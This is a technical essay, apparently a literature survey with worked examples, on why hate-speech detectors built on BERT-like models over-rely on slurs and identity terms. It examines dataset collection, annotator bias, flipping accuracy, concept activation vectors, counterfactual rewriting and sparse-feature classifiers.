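Exposure to abusive language in training can also help a detector. In *Thesis Distillation* (2023), Elsafoury reports that word embeddings trained on Twitter, Urban Dictionary and the two message boards were better at sorting offensive terms and detecting hate speech than embeddings trained on Wikipedia and news. A model already trained on many examples of slurs in use starts fine-tuning with more relevant information. But Elsafoury and colleagues found no evidence that the closeness of group names to swear words explains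 how well detectors perform.

### Collecting posts with word lists

Most posts are harmless, so annotators who read a random sample find little hate. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) describes a random sample from Gab in which annotators labeled only 2,027 of 24,353 training posts (8%) as hate, even though hate is unusually common on Gab. In HateXplain, annotators labeled 5,227 of 11,093 Gab posts (47%) as hate. The two projects defined hate differently, but much of the gap is probably due to HateXplain's use of word lists to select posts.

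Mathew and colleagues collected the posts in HateXplain using a word list merged from three earlier ones. *Hate begets Hate* (2019), a study of Gab by members of the same team, shows how researchers build such a list. They started with "high-precision" keywords, which occur mostly in hateful posts, from Urban Dictionary and Hatebase, an online database of hate terms. They then used word embeddings trained on Gab posts to add local terms and variant spellings, including more than five of the n-word. The words on the list were therefore strongly associated with hate before any annotator saw the posts.

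Other datasets have a similar history. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used set of 24,783 tweets whose creators started from 1,000 Hatebase terms. Crowd workers labelled 83% of the tweets as hateful or offensive.

It's tempting to conclude that searching for a slur makes its uses look more hateful than they are. But the search alone doesn't have this effect. If 26% of all posts with a certain slur are hateful, then about 26% of a random sample of those posts will be hateful as well. The share changes only if hateful uses are more likely to enter the dataset than harmless ones. Write $h$ for hateful, $n$ for harmless and $w$ for the word, and let $r_h$ and $r_n$ be the shares of hateful and harmless posts with the word that end up in the dataset. Then

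$$\frac{P_{\text{data}}(h\mid w)}{P_{\text{data}}(n\mid w)}=\frac{P_{\text{traffic}}(h\mid w)}{P_{\text{traffic}}(n\mid w)}\times\frac{r_h}{r_n}$$

One way to raise $r_h$ above $r_n$ is to take many posts from a platform where people mostly use the slur as an attack. These counts are invented:

| | Posts with the slur | Hateful | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mainstream platform | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
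| Small, lightly moderated platform | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| All traffic on both platforms | 11,000 | 2,900 | 26% |
| Dataset: 100 posts from the large platform, 500 from the small one | 600 | 470 | 78% |

The dataset includes 16% of the hateful posts that contain the slur but only 1.6% of the harmless posts that contain it. This raises the odds that a post with the slur is hateful tenfold, from 0.36 to 3.6, even though the researchers sampled fairly within each platform.

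HateXplain combines Twitter and Gab posts that contain words from a list. Among posts with a majority label, 66% of those from Twitter are "normal", compared with 20% of those from Gab. The listed words that appear may differ between the platforms, so this isn't a clean comparison of how people use the same word. Still, a detector trained only on the Twitter half would be trained on far more harmless posts containing listed words than one trained only on the Gab half.

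In one respect, word lists make it harder for a detector to rely on vocabulary. When harmless posts come from the same search as the hateful ones, all of them contain some listed word, so the detector has to learn which listed words matter, or how people are using them. If the harmless posts came from a random sample instead, hardly any would contain a slur, and the detector could separate the classes by looking for slurs alone.

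Mathew and colleagues report what share of hateful posts contain the most prominent words, but judging how strongly those words predict the label also requires knowing how many harmless posts contain them. The content words that annotators highlighted most often in hateful posts were the n-word, a slur for Jews and a dated spelling of "Muslims". At least one of these occurs in 30% of the hateful posts. For offensive posts, the top three were a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, a sexist insult and "white", which together cover 47% of the posts, so even an ordinary colour word can become a clue to the toxic label.

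### Why the word gets a large weight

The simplest detector would check only whether a post contains the slur. Let $x$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The detector computes a score $b+wx$ and turns it into a probability that the post is hateful, $p=1/(1+e^{-(b+wx)})$. Training adjusts the starting score $b$ and the word's weight $w$.

Suppose the invented dataset also contains 1,400 posts with other words from the list, 420 of them hateful. Let $y$ be 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one. For a post with the slur, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $p-y$. For any other post it is zero. If both parameters start at zero, the detector gives every post a probability of 0.5, and the derivatives add up to

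$$600\times0.5-470=-170$$

Gradient descent moves a parameter against its derivative, so it raises $w$. It goes on doing so until the predicted number of hateful posts among the 600 matches the actual 470. At that point

$$b=\ln\frac{420}{980}=-0.85,\qquad b+w=\ln\frac{470}{130}=1.29,\qquad w=2.13$$

A post with the slur now gets a probability of 78%, well above a threshold of 0.5, whatever else it contains.

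If the same detector could train on all traffic, and 1% of posts without the slur were hateful, $w$ would be even larger, at 3.57. But $b$ would be −4.60, so a post with the slur would score only 26%. The slur is a strong clue in both cases, but hate is so common in the dataset that a weaker clue is enough to push a post over the threshold. Some false alarms may therefore come from using a dataset's starting score on a platform where hate is rare, rather than from an excessive weight on the slur.

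A real detector can also use context, which would help it with the 130 harmless posts. Suppose "called me a" occurs in 15 of those posts and in no others. Once the detector has learned the slur's weight, each of the 15 has an error of 0.78, so together they exert a pull of about 12 on the phrase's weight, compared with the initial pull of 170 on the slur's weight. Reclaimed, quoted and explanatory uses need different clues, each of which may be just as rare. More training would let the detector learn them, but fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes over the data.

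BERT has no separate weight for each word. It classifies a post from the summary $C$, and with two labels the derivative of the loss with respect to $C$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial C}=(p-y)\,(W_{\text{toxic}}-W_{\text{non-toxic}})$$

where $p$ is now the probability of "toxic", $y$ is 1 for a toxic post, and $W_{\text{toxic}}$ and $W_{\text{non-toxic}}$ are the rows of the final layer. Only the first factor depends on the post's label, so all toxic posts pull their summaries in the same direction, whichever group they attack. The parameters below change to produce that movement, and one way to do this is to make slurs contribute more to it.

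A pre-existing slur direction would help the model learn rare slurs, because strengthening its response to one slur also strengthens its response to the others. A rare slur could then end up in the same cluster as common ones. Without that direction, the model would have to learn about each slur separately, and training would hardly change how it handles a slur that occurs in three posts.

### Who labels the posts

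If annotators mark harmless uses of a word as offensive, the training data will overstate the link between the word and the label, even if the researchers sampled posts perfectly. Sap and colleagues looked for this problem in tweets written in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. They used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. In the dataset built from Hatebase terms, the probability that a tweet was in the dialect had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In a second dataset of about 100,000 tweets, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

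These correlations don't isolate the effect of the annotators' attitudes, because the in-group form of the n-word may count towards the dialect estimate, bring a tweet into a dataset collected by searching for slurs, and lead an annotator to label the tweet offensive. In the first dataset, the correlation with "hate speech" was slightly negative (−0.06). The annotators found the tweets offensive but not hateful. Researchers lose this distinction when they merge the two labels into "toxic", as they often do with HateXplain.

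Sap and colleagues then trained a detector on each dataset, using small networks of a type older than BERT. The first detector wrongly flagged 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets, at 94% against 88%, presumably because annotators had labelled so many of them offensive that a detector could score well by flagging nearly all of them. On a separate collection of tweets, the detectors labelled tweets in African American English offensive or abusive about twice as often as those in white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues treat this gap as bias, explicitly assuming that neither dialect is more toxic on average.

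Their best evidence about annotators comes from an experiment that asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Some workers saw only the text. Others also saw the tweet's likely dialect and were told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group was told to consider the author's likely race directly. For tweets in African American English, 43% of answers were "yes" with the text alone, 33% with the dialect, and 30% with the race instructions.

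The words were the same in all conditions, so the text alone did not determine the labels. It's less clear which labels were better. Workers may have understood the author's meaning more accurately, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, so a different pool might have reacted differently.

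Annotators' opinions of the targeted group may also affect their labels. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), a sample of US adults rated eight social groups on traits such as friendliness, then labelled whether posts about those groups attacked the group's dignity. The researchers expected that how warm or competent people considered a group would be associated with how often they saw hate and how often they disagreed with other annotators. Such an effect would be hard to remove by majority vote, which filters out only the views that few annotators share.

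The most recent evidence suggests that annotators' race makes little difference to how they rate attacks on people of colour. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) analysed 44,813 annotation records from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They represented each comment as a weighted average of its word vectors and tested whether the same content predicted the hate scores of white annotators and annotators of colour.

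Mostly the same content predicted high hate-speech scores from white annotators and annotators of colour. For both groups, slurs, talk of extermination and comparisons to vermin went with high scores. White annotators gave slightly higher scores on average. The groups' differences in which content predicted a high score were statistically significant, but they explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the shared pattern, which is less than 1% of the total. White annotators seemed more sensitive to explicit attack words, and annotators of colour to material that depends on context. This finding is shaky, because the words involved changed when Ostrowicki and Plisiecki used a different set of word vectors. They also treated all the records as independent, although the same annotators and comments recur, which tends to make small effects look more certain than they are.

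The result is consistent with the earlier one on dialect. Sap and colleagues studied how annotators read tweets in a Black dialect, while the 2026 analysis covers comments aimed at people of colour. Annotators can agree about such comments and still misread the dialect. The link between slurs used as attacks and the toxic label therefore probably doesn't depend much on the annotators' race.

In the same analysis, the model explained 66% of the variation in hate scores even though it averaged word vectors and so ignored word order. It couldn't distinguish "he called me a [slur]" from the same words shuffled. A detector can therefore reduce much of its training loss using vocabulary alone.

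### Slurs missing from the training data

A word that never occurs in the training posts gets no weight in the one-word detector, because the derivative for its weight is always zero. BERT could still recognise the word as a slur, either from the rest of the sentence or because pre-training had placed it along the slur direction. Pre-training cannot have done this if the word became a slur later, and it may not have done so for an old word with a new derogatory sense, since the pre-training text mostly uses the harmless sense.

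Young people's language is a good place to look for such words. Fillies et al. (2023) published a hate-speech dataset of youth language from March 2021 to June 2022, several years after the original BERT was released. In *Youth language and emerging slurs* (*AI and Ethics*), Fillies and Paschke (2025) built one test set of emerging hate terms, one of established terms, and one to check for overfitting. They compared three research detectors and one commercial one, and report that adolescent language affects how well detectors classify hate speech.

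Comparing how a detector handles new and established slurs helps show what it has learned. If it catches a familiar slur but misses a new one in an equally hostile sentence, it was relying heavily on the familiar word. If it catches both, it may be using the context. Adult annotators may not recognise the new word either. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues study language that young people find toxic and adults don't. If adults label such posts "normal", the detector will learn that the new slur is harmless.

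Fillies and Paschke also fine-tuned a detector for youth language to reduce the problem. But their study covers only slurs in hateful speech, so it can't show how the new detector treats a teenager who quotes one of these words or uses it among friends. A detector that sees a new slur only in hateful posts will learn to link it to the hateful label, as it did with older slurs.

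## Whether the detector's verdicts depend on these clusters

A model can store information that has no effect on its verdicts. Pre-trained BERT groups percentages separately from sums of money, and a hate-speech detector built on it may keep that distinction without using it. A slur cluster could also have no effect. To find out, researchers have to add or remove words in a post, or alter the numbers the model computes from the unchanged post, and see whether the verdict changes.

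Adding a slur to a harmless post tests whether the slur is enough to produce a toxic verdict, while removing a slur from a toxic post tests whether the verdict depends on it. The two tests can give different results for the same detector. If it flags every post with a slur but also catches most hate without one, adding slurs would change its verdicts much more often than removing them.

### Adding words from toxic clusters

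Durrani and colleagues took words from polarised concepts and put them, one at a time, in front of other posts. Let $G$ be the words in a toxic concept and $S$ a set of posts that the detector has classified as non-toxic. The concept's *flipping accuracy* is

$$F(G,S)=\frac{1}{|G|\,|S|}\sum_{w\in G}\sum_{s\in S}\gamma(w,s)$$

where $\gamma(w,s)$ is 1 if putting the word $w$ in front of the post $s$ changes the verdict to toxic, and 0 if it doesn't. Ten words and 100 posts give 1,000 new texts. If the detector calls 590 of them toxic, the flipping accuracy is 59%.

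The same formula works in the other direction, with words from non-toxic concepts and posts that the detector called toxic. Durrani and colleagues computed the flipping accuracy of each polarised concept on a small held-out set, then reported the average of the top five concepts for each label on the test set.

| Detector | Change of verdict | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
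| BERT | non-toxic to toxic | 65.2% | 41.5% | 59.3% |
| BERT | toxic to non-toxic | 11.2% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | non-toxic to toxic | 57.7% | 69.0% | 38.9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | toxic to non-toxic | 7.2% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| ALBERT | non-toxic to toxic | 84.9% | 65.4% | 91.5% |
| ALBERT | toxic to non-toxic | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Durrani and colleagues cite these figures in support of their conclusion about lexical triggers.

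The layer numbers show only where the clusters came from. Durrani and colleagues changed the text itself, so each added word passed through every layer, and its new representation may not belong to the cluster that supplied it. Flipping accuracy therefore measures the effect of the added words, which were chosen using the clusters. The three detectors were also tested with different words, each set drawn from that detector's own clusters, so ALBERT's higher figures may partly reflect harsher words.

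Still, the test helps with the problem of leaking labels. Ordinary words that ended up in a toxic cluster only because they came from toxic posts should have little effect when added to the start of a new post. The high figures therefore suggest that some toxic clusters contain words that themselves affect the detector's verdict. The table doesn't show how many clusters do, because it covers only the top five.

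### Why a flip may not be a mistake

If a slur were added to the front of the harmless post "See you at the match tonight," most people would read it as addressing someone by the slur, and "toxic" would be the right verdict. The toxic class in HateXplain also includes posts that annotators found merely offensive, which makes the new label even easier to defend. Durrani and colleagues don't report asking anyone to relabel the new texts, so their figures combine correct and mistaken changes of verdict.

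The starting posts were also chosen because the detector had judged them non-toxic. Detectors miss some toxic posts, so some of the starting posts may be toxic. If adding a word to one of those changes the verdict to toxic, the new verdict is correct.

The low figures in the other direction are just as ambiguous. A friendly word in front of a hateful post doesn't make it harmless, so a perfect detector would rarely change its verdict either. In sentiment analysis, where praise and criticism can outweigh each other, BERT changed its verdict in 41% to 45% of trials in both directions.

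There is also no reported control with random words. Adding any stray word to the front of a text makes it look unlike the training posts, which might be enough to change the verdict. If neutral words flipped 5% of verdicts, the choice of words would account for nearly all of BERT's 59.3% in the last layer, but if they flipped 40%, it would account for only about a third. The low toxic-to-non-toxic figures show that an extra word seldom changes a toxic verdict, but non-toxic verdicts may be less stable.

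How easily a verdict flips depends on how far the post's initial score is from the threshold. In the one-word detector described earlier, the slur adds 2.13 to the raw score. With a threshold of 0.5, this flips the verdict on a post with a toxicity score of 0.30, which rises to 0.78, but not on a post at 0.05, which rises only to 0.31.

Flipping accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how the flips are spread across words and posts. In the example with 1,000 texts, an accuracy of 59% could mean that all ten words flip the same 59 posts, which would suggest that the detector was unsure about those posts. It could also mean that five words flip all 100 posts and the other five flip 18 each, which would point to a few powerful triggers.

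Even at face value, most of the figures are too low for these words to count as a *sufficient signal*, a feature that determines the label whatever the context. Words from XLM-RoBERTa's last layer left the verdict unchanged in 61% of trials, and only ALBERT comes close to sufficiency, at 91.5%.

Durrani and colleagues don't say whether the top five concepts were slur clusters, and some may have consisted of swear words. This affects how to interpret a flip, because a swear word in front of a friendly sentence is less clearly an attack on anyone than a slur is.

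### Concept activation vectors

Adding a slur to a text can change the correct verdict. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the text unchanged and moving the detector's internal representation of it towards a concept.

They run a set of texts that express the concept and a set of random texts through the detector, and record the summary $C$ of each text. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of summaries apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept texts, is the *concept activation vector*, $v$. It resembles the slur direction that Hoeken and colleagues computed, but it comes from summaries of whole texts rather than pairs of words.

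Let $h(C)$ be the raw score for the abusive label. The *directional derivative* measures how fast this score rises as the summary of a text $x$ moves along $v$:

$$D_v(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h(C_x+\epsilon v)-h(C_x)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h(C_x)\cdot v$$

Suppose a summary had only two numbers, the gradient $\nabla h$ were (0.5, 3) and the concept vector were (0, 1). The derivative would be 3, so a step of 0.01 along the concept vector would raise the raw score by about 0.03. If the last stage of the detector is a single linear layer, the gradient is the same for every text. Detectors based on RoBERTa usually have an extra non-linear step there, so the derivative varies between texts.

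Researchers can then report a direction score, which is the share of texts with a positive derivative, or a magnitude score, which is the sum of the positive derivatives divided by the number of texts. Because one batch of examples may give an odd vector, they repeat the procedure with many batches and compare the results with those for random concepts.

The technique comes from computer vision. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) used it in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* to measure how sensitive a trained model is to explicit and to implicit abuse. They found that general abuse detectors were fairly reliable on explicit abuse outside their training domain but failed to detect new, subtler kinds. We would expect this pattern if the detectors depended on openly abusive words, but implicit abuse is also harder to recognize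 for other reasons.

### False global sufficiency

A year later, members of the same team asked whether detectors treat a relevant concept as enough on its own to flag a text. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships Learned by Abusive Language Classifiers*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) call a concept *globally sufficient* for a label if the label applies whenever the concept is present. A detector has learned *false global sufficiency* if it flags every text that contains the concept, although some of those texts are harmless. The team distinguishes this error, in which the detector relies on a relevant concept and ignores everything else, from a spurious correlation, in which the concept is unrelated to the label.

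Their main concept was describing a protected group with negative emotion words, such as "disgusting". They took 280 texts from HateCheck, half of them hateful, as in "[group] are disgusting", and half denouncing such hate, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." A detector that treated the concept as sufficient to label a text hateful would flag all 280.

The three public detectors tested are all based on RoBERTa and are named here after their training data. None specializes in hate speech. "Jigsaw" detects toxicity in Wikipedia and news-site comments. "Civil Comments" also detects toxicity, but was trained for fairness across identity groups as well as accuracy. "TweetEval" detects offensive language and was fine-tuned on only about 12,000 labelled tweets.

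For each detector, Nejadgholi and colleagues computed accuracy on the 280 texts at every threshold from 0 to 1. They defined the false sufficiency score as $1-A$, where $A$ is the area under the resulting curve.

This score has a simple meaning. A hateful text with a score of 0.7 counts as correct at 70% of thresholds, because the detector flags it at any threshold up to 0.7. A harmless text with a score of 0.7 counts as correct at the other 30%. If $m_h$ is the mean score of the hateful texts and $m_n$ the mean score of the harmless ones, then

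$$A=\frac{m_h+(1-m_n)}{2},\qquad 1-A=\frac{1-(m_h-m_n)}{2}$$

So the false sufficiency score depends only on the gap between the two means. It is 0 if every hateful text scores 1 and every harmless text scores 0, and 0.5 if the means are equal. In the table, the gaps follow from this formula, and the values for random concepts are in brackets.

| Detector | False sufficiency | Gap between mean scores | Direction score | Magnitude score |
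|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

On average, the TweetEval detector gave text denouncing hate practically the same score as text expressing it. The other two detectors distinguished them only somewhat better.

A score of 0.50 does not by itself show over-reliance on the concept, because a detector that labelled all 280 texts harmless would also score 0.50. Nejadgholi and colleagues plotted the scores and ruled this out, because all three detectors flagged most texts of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds.

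The measure also penalizes detectors whose scores lie close together. A detector that gave every hateful text 0.55 and every harmless text 0.45 would separate them perfectly at a threshold of 0.5, yet its false sufficiency score would be 0.45, worse than two of the three in the table. Nejadgholi and colleagues defend averaging over thresholds by arguing that different uses call for different thresholds. That is a reason to prefer a detector with well-separated scores, but a narrow gap doesn't mean the detector ignores context.

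To compute the concept vectors, they wrote short sentences of the form "[group] are [word]", using the seven groups in HateCheck and nearly 400 words for disgust and anger. They measured the derivatives on 2,000 tweets. In two of the detectors, moving the summary towards the concept raised the score of every tweet. Random concepts also raised the score for 70% of tweets on average, with wide variation, so this result is less striking than it sounds. TweetEval stands out more clearly on the magnitude score.

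TweetEval was the worst of the three detectors on both the HateCheck texts and the magnitude score, but two unrelated measures would agree on the worst of three detectors a third of the time. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend the measures only for comparing detectors, not as absolute scores.

They also tested sentences about groups that HateCheck doesn't treat as protected, such as doctors, teachers and Canadians. For words of disgust, the false sufficiency scores were 0.08 for Jigsaw, 0.13 for Civil Comments and 0.36 for TweetEval. The gaps between the means, calculated with the same formula, were 0.84, 0.74 and 0.28, so the Jigsaw and Civil Comments detectors separated these sentences well.

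The wording may explain the improvement. In HateCheck, the harmless texts repeat the insult to condemn it. In the new set, the abusive sentences call a group "trash" or "abhorrent", while the harmless ones describe how a group feels, such as "infuriated by the injustice". A detector that relied on particular insulting words would do well on the new set and badly on HateCheck, as Jigsaw and Civil Comments did. But the groups also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

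None of these tests involves slurs, so the results may not carry over to them. People call food and weather disgusting, whereas the conventional use of a slur is to demean a group. A slur is therefore stronger evidence of hate speech than an emotion word is, and a detector could well be more prone to false sufficiency with slurs.

### Subtracting a cluster from the summary

Yu and colleagues tested latent concepts more directly by making a large change to the summary instead of an infinitesimal one. For each comment, they found the word or marker that most influenced the verdict and identified its last-layer cluster. They then subtracted the average of the training representations in that cluster from the comment's summary and had the detector's final stage classify the result.

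When Yu and colleagues subtracted the cluster averages in their RoBERTa toxicity detector, 46.4% of its verdicts changed and its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 51.8%. Subtracting random vectors of the same length changed only 0.13% of verdicts. Subtracting cluster averages changed 44.0% of verdicts in sentiment analysis but only 8.8% in natural language inference, where they suspect the relevant information is spread over several concepts.

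Random vectors are a weak control, so the contrast between 46.4% and 0.13% is less decisive than it looks. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. It therefore moves the toxicity score only about 4% as far as an equally long vector that points straight from non-toxic to toxic.

Almost any cluster average would have a large component in that direction, because nearly every cluster in this layer comes from comments that share a label. Subtracting a toxic cluster's average removes much of what marks a summary as toxic, whether the cluster contains slurs, commas or the markers at the front of comments.

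The drop in accuracy fits this explanation. If a summary is close to its cluster's average, the subtraction leaves little behind, and the detector may give most comments the same default label. In a set with similar numbers of toxic and harmless comments, about half the verdicts would then change.

A more informative control would subtract the average of a different cluster with the same label. If a toxic cluster without slurs changed as many verdicts as a slur cluster, the effect would come from the label information that both contain. Yu and colleagues show that the verdict depends on information in the clusters, but this is expected in the last layer, which is one step from the detector's answer.

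### Rewriting comments without the suspected shortcut

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) returned to changing the text, but removed features instead of adding them. They also tried to keep the correct label the same, a step missing from flipping accuracy.

Their procedure first looks for candidate shortcuts. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any text. Statistical tests then keep only the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate samples. For a large set of comments from news sites, this reduced 1,695 candidates to ten.

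GPT-4o next rewrites comments that contain a pattern, with instructions to remove it and preserve the label. The line of code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. Ravuru and Srivastava compare the detector's toxicity score before and after:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{toxic}\mid\text{rewritten comment})-p(\text{toxic}\mid\text{original comment})$$

They count a detector as relying on a pattern if the score falls by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. Both of their detectors, one based on BERT and one on RoBERTa, met this standard for all ten patterns. Six of the patterns are listed below, with the changes in percentage points.

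| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

If the rewritten comments are still toxic, the detectors depend so heavily on insults that they often miss toxic comments that contain none. The detectors depend second most on names of groups, which is relevant to the false alarms on harmless mentions of those groups.

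However, the figures overstate the effect of each pattern. When a comment contained several of the ten, GPT-4o removed them together, so a comment that lost its interjections may also have lost an insult. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore call their figures upper bounds. In a stricter test, which removed one pattern and kept the others, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT, while the other nine patterns did. Other edits may therefore account for much of the 24-point drop for interjections and part of the larger drops.

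The rewriting may also have softened the comments. A human reviewer read 50 of the rewritten news comments and judged that the original label still fit 49. But the sample had five comments per pattern, so only five tested the removal of derogatory terms. It's hard to take "idiot" out of an insult without making it milder, and five cases are too few to show that GPT-4o usually avoided this.

The same procedure showed no reliance on sentiment words in film reviews, so it doesn't flag every word associated with a label. Removing words such as "horrible" changed BERT's score by an average of 0.3 points on the sentiment dataset that Durrani and colleagues also used. But when they added words from polarised concepts to such sentences, their BERT model changed its verdict in more than 40% of trials.

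The two results are compatible, because a strong word can be enough to change the verdict on a new sentence even when the sentence it came from contains plenty of other evidence for the same verdict. The comparison is rough, since the words differed and Ravuru and Srivastava tested only five sentiment patterns on one trained model. Still, a high flipping accuracy for slurs wouldn't show that a detector misses hate speech without them.

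Ravuru and Srivastava expected the null result because sentiment words directly express what the task measures. "Idiot" arguably expresses toxicity just as directly, yet the pair list derogatory terms among the shortcuts.

In their natural language inference experiments, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns found, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. A word can therefore have the same statistical link with a label in the training posts and still influence one model's verdicts more than another's, so these findings may not generalize across models.

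### A classifier made of sparse features

Another way to judge internal features is to build a classifier from them alone. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) does this with Qwen3, a family of general-purpose models from Alibaba. The Qwen Team trained sparse autoencoders with tens of thousands of features and looked for those that respond to toxic text.

They used comments in 13 languages. In each language, 4,000 comments served to find the features and another 1,000 to test them, with equal numbers of toxic and clean comments in both sets. A feature "fires" on a comment if it is active at any token. For each feature $f$, the team computed

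$$\Delta_f=P(f\text{ fires}\mid\text{toxic})-P(f\text{ fires}\mid\text{clean})$$

and kept between one and ten features with the largest differences in a layer. The classifier calls a comment toxic if any of these features fires anywhere in it. There are no weights to learn.

In English, the best layers gave an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic comments that are flagged. On 500 toxic and 500 clean comments, catching 450 of the toxic ones with 50 false alarms would give 0.90, while flagging everything would give 0.67. Using more than a few features improved performance little, and finding the features with a tenth of the examples still gave about 99% of the original performance.

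So a handful of internal features can hold most of the information needed to sort these comments, even in a model not fine-tuned to detect toxicity. The classifier is designed to flag a comment as toxic if any one of these features fires. This crude rule works well on the test comments, but its precision would drop where toxicity is rare, as any detector's does.

The rule also limits how the classifier can use context. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of a slur can reflect the words before it but not those after it. In "He called me a [slur]", a feature at the slur could in principle not fire because of the opening words. In "[slur] is a word I never use", the explanation comes too late to affect whether the feature fires, and if it does fire, nothing later in the comment can cancel it.

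The features found in English also worked fairly well in several European languages, including Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. So they don't simply detect English words, and may respond to hostility or to the meaning of common insults across related languages. *Qwen-Scope* gives no separate results for slurs or identity terms in this experiment, so we can't tell from the F1 score whether the errors are concentrated there.

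A good classifier made from Qwen3's features also doesn't show that Qwen3 itself would use them if someone asked it to judge a comment. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the features and ask it again. The Qwen Team only read the features in its toxicity experiment, but elsewhere it suppressed a Chinese-language feature and stopped a model from slipping into Chinese while answering in English.

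### How close the tests come to slurs

| Test | What the researchers changed | Connection with slurs |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping accuracy | The word at the front of a post | Probably includes slurs, but mixed with other words from toxic clusters |
| Concept activation vectors | The summary, by a tiny step | None: the concept was negative emotion about groups |
| Subtracting a cluster | The summary, by a large step | Includes slurs only where the most influential cluster contained them |
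| Rewriting comments | The wording of a comment | No separate test: the nearest pattern is derogatory terms such as "idiot" |
| Sparse features | Nothing | No separate results |

Flipping accuracy comes closest to testing this, and a few small changes would make it a proper test of slurs: reporting results for each cluster, adding neutral words as a control, and relabeling the altered posts. But it would still test the words rather than the cluster. To test cluster 227, researchers could take posts that contain one of its slurs, replace the slur's representation in layer 10 with that of a neutral word for the same group, and let the last two layers run as usual. If the toxicity score fell, that would show that the detector uses the information in the cluster. No change would be harder to interpret, because by layer 10 the other words' representations and the summary already contain information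 about the slur.

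## False alarms on ordinary mentions of identity groups

A slur is derogatory by convention, so there is some reason for a detector to flag it. "Gay" is an ordinary word, yet early toxicity detectors gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the comments they had used for training.

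### How an ordinary word becomes a clue

Dixon and colleagues trained their detectors on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They drew up a list of 51 identity terms and compared how often some of them occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. By Bayes' rule, the share of comments with a word $w$ that are toxic is

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid w)=\frac{P(w\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(w)}$$

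About 9.6% of the comments in a held-out sample were toxic. The estimates in the last column are based on this rate, and they are rough because the published percentages have only one or two digits.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
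| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

If the one-word detector described earlier looked only for "gay", it would give every comment containing the word a toxicity score of about 0.58. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all of them, including roughly 270 harmless comments in its own training data. The score for "Muslim" would be 0.19, too low to flag a comment without other evidence.

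The networks that Dixon and colleagues trained could also use context. But the researchers argue that with so few examples, training did not force the networks to tell one use of the word from another. "I am a gay man" offers very little context, because its other four words are among the most common in English. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so the sentence's length makes it more likely to be flagged.

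An experiment supports this explanation. When Dixon and colleagues added harmless encyclopedia text containing the most over-represented terms, the false positive rates for different terms moved closer together. Adding the same amount of random encyclopedia text didn't have this effect.

Dixon and colleagues say a detector has *unintended bias* if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. They distinguish this from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss topics that involve the word "gay". If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word may appear sooner than others.

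### Metrics for subgroups

A false positive rate depends on the threshold, so *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) used the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ordering gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The paper computed three versions of the AUC for each identity group, which differ in where the texts come from.

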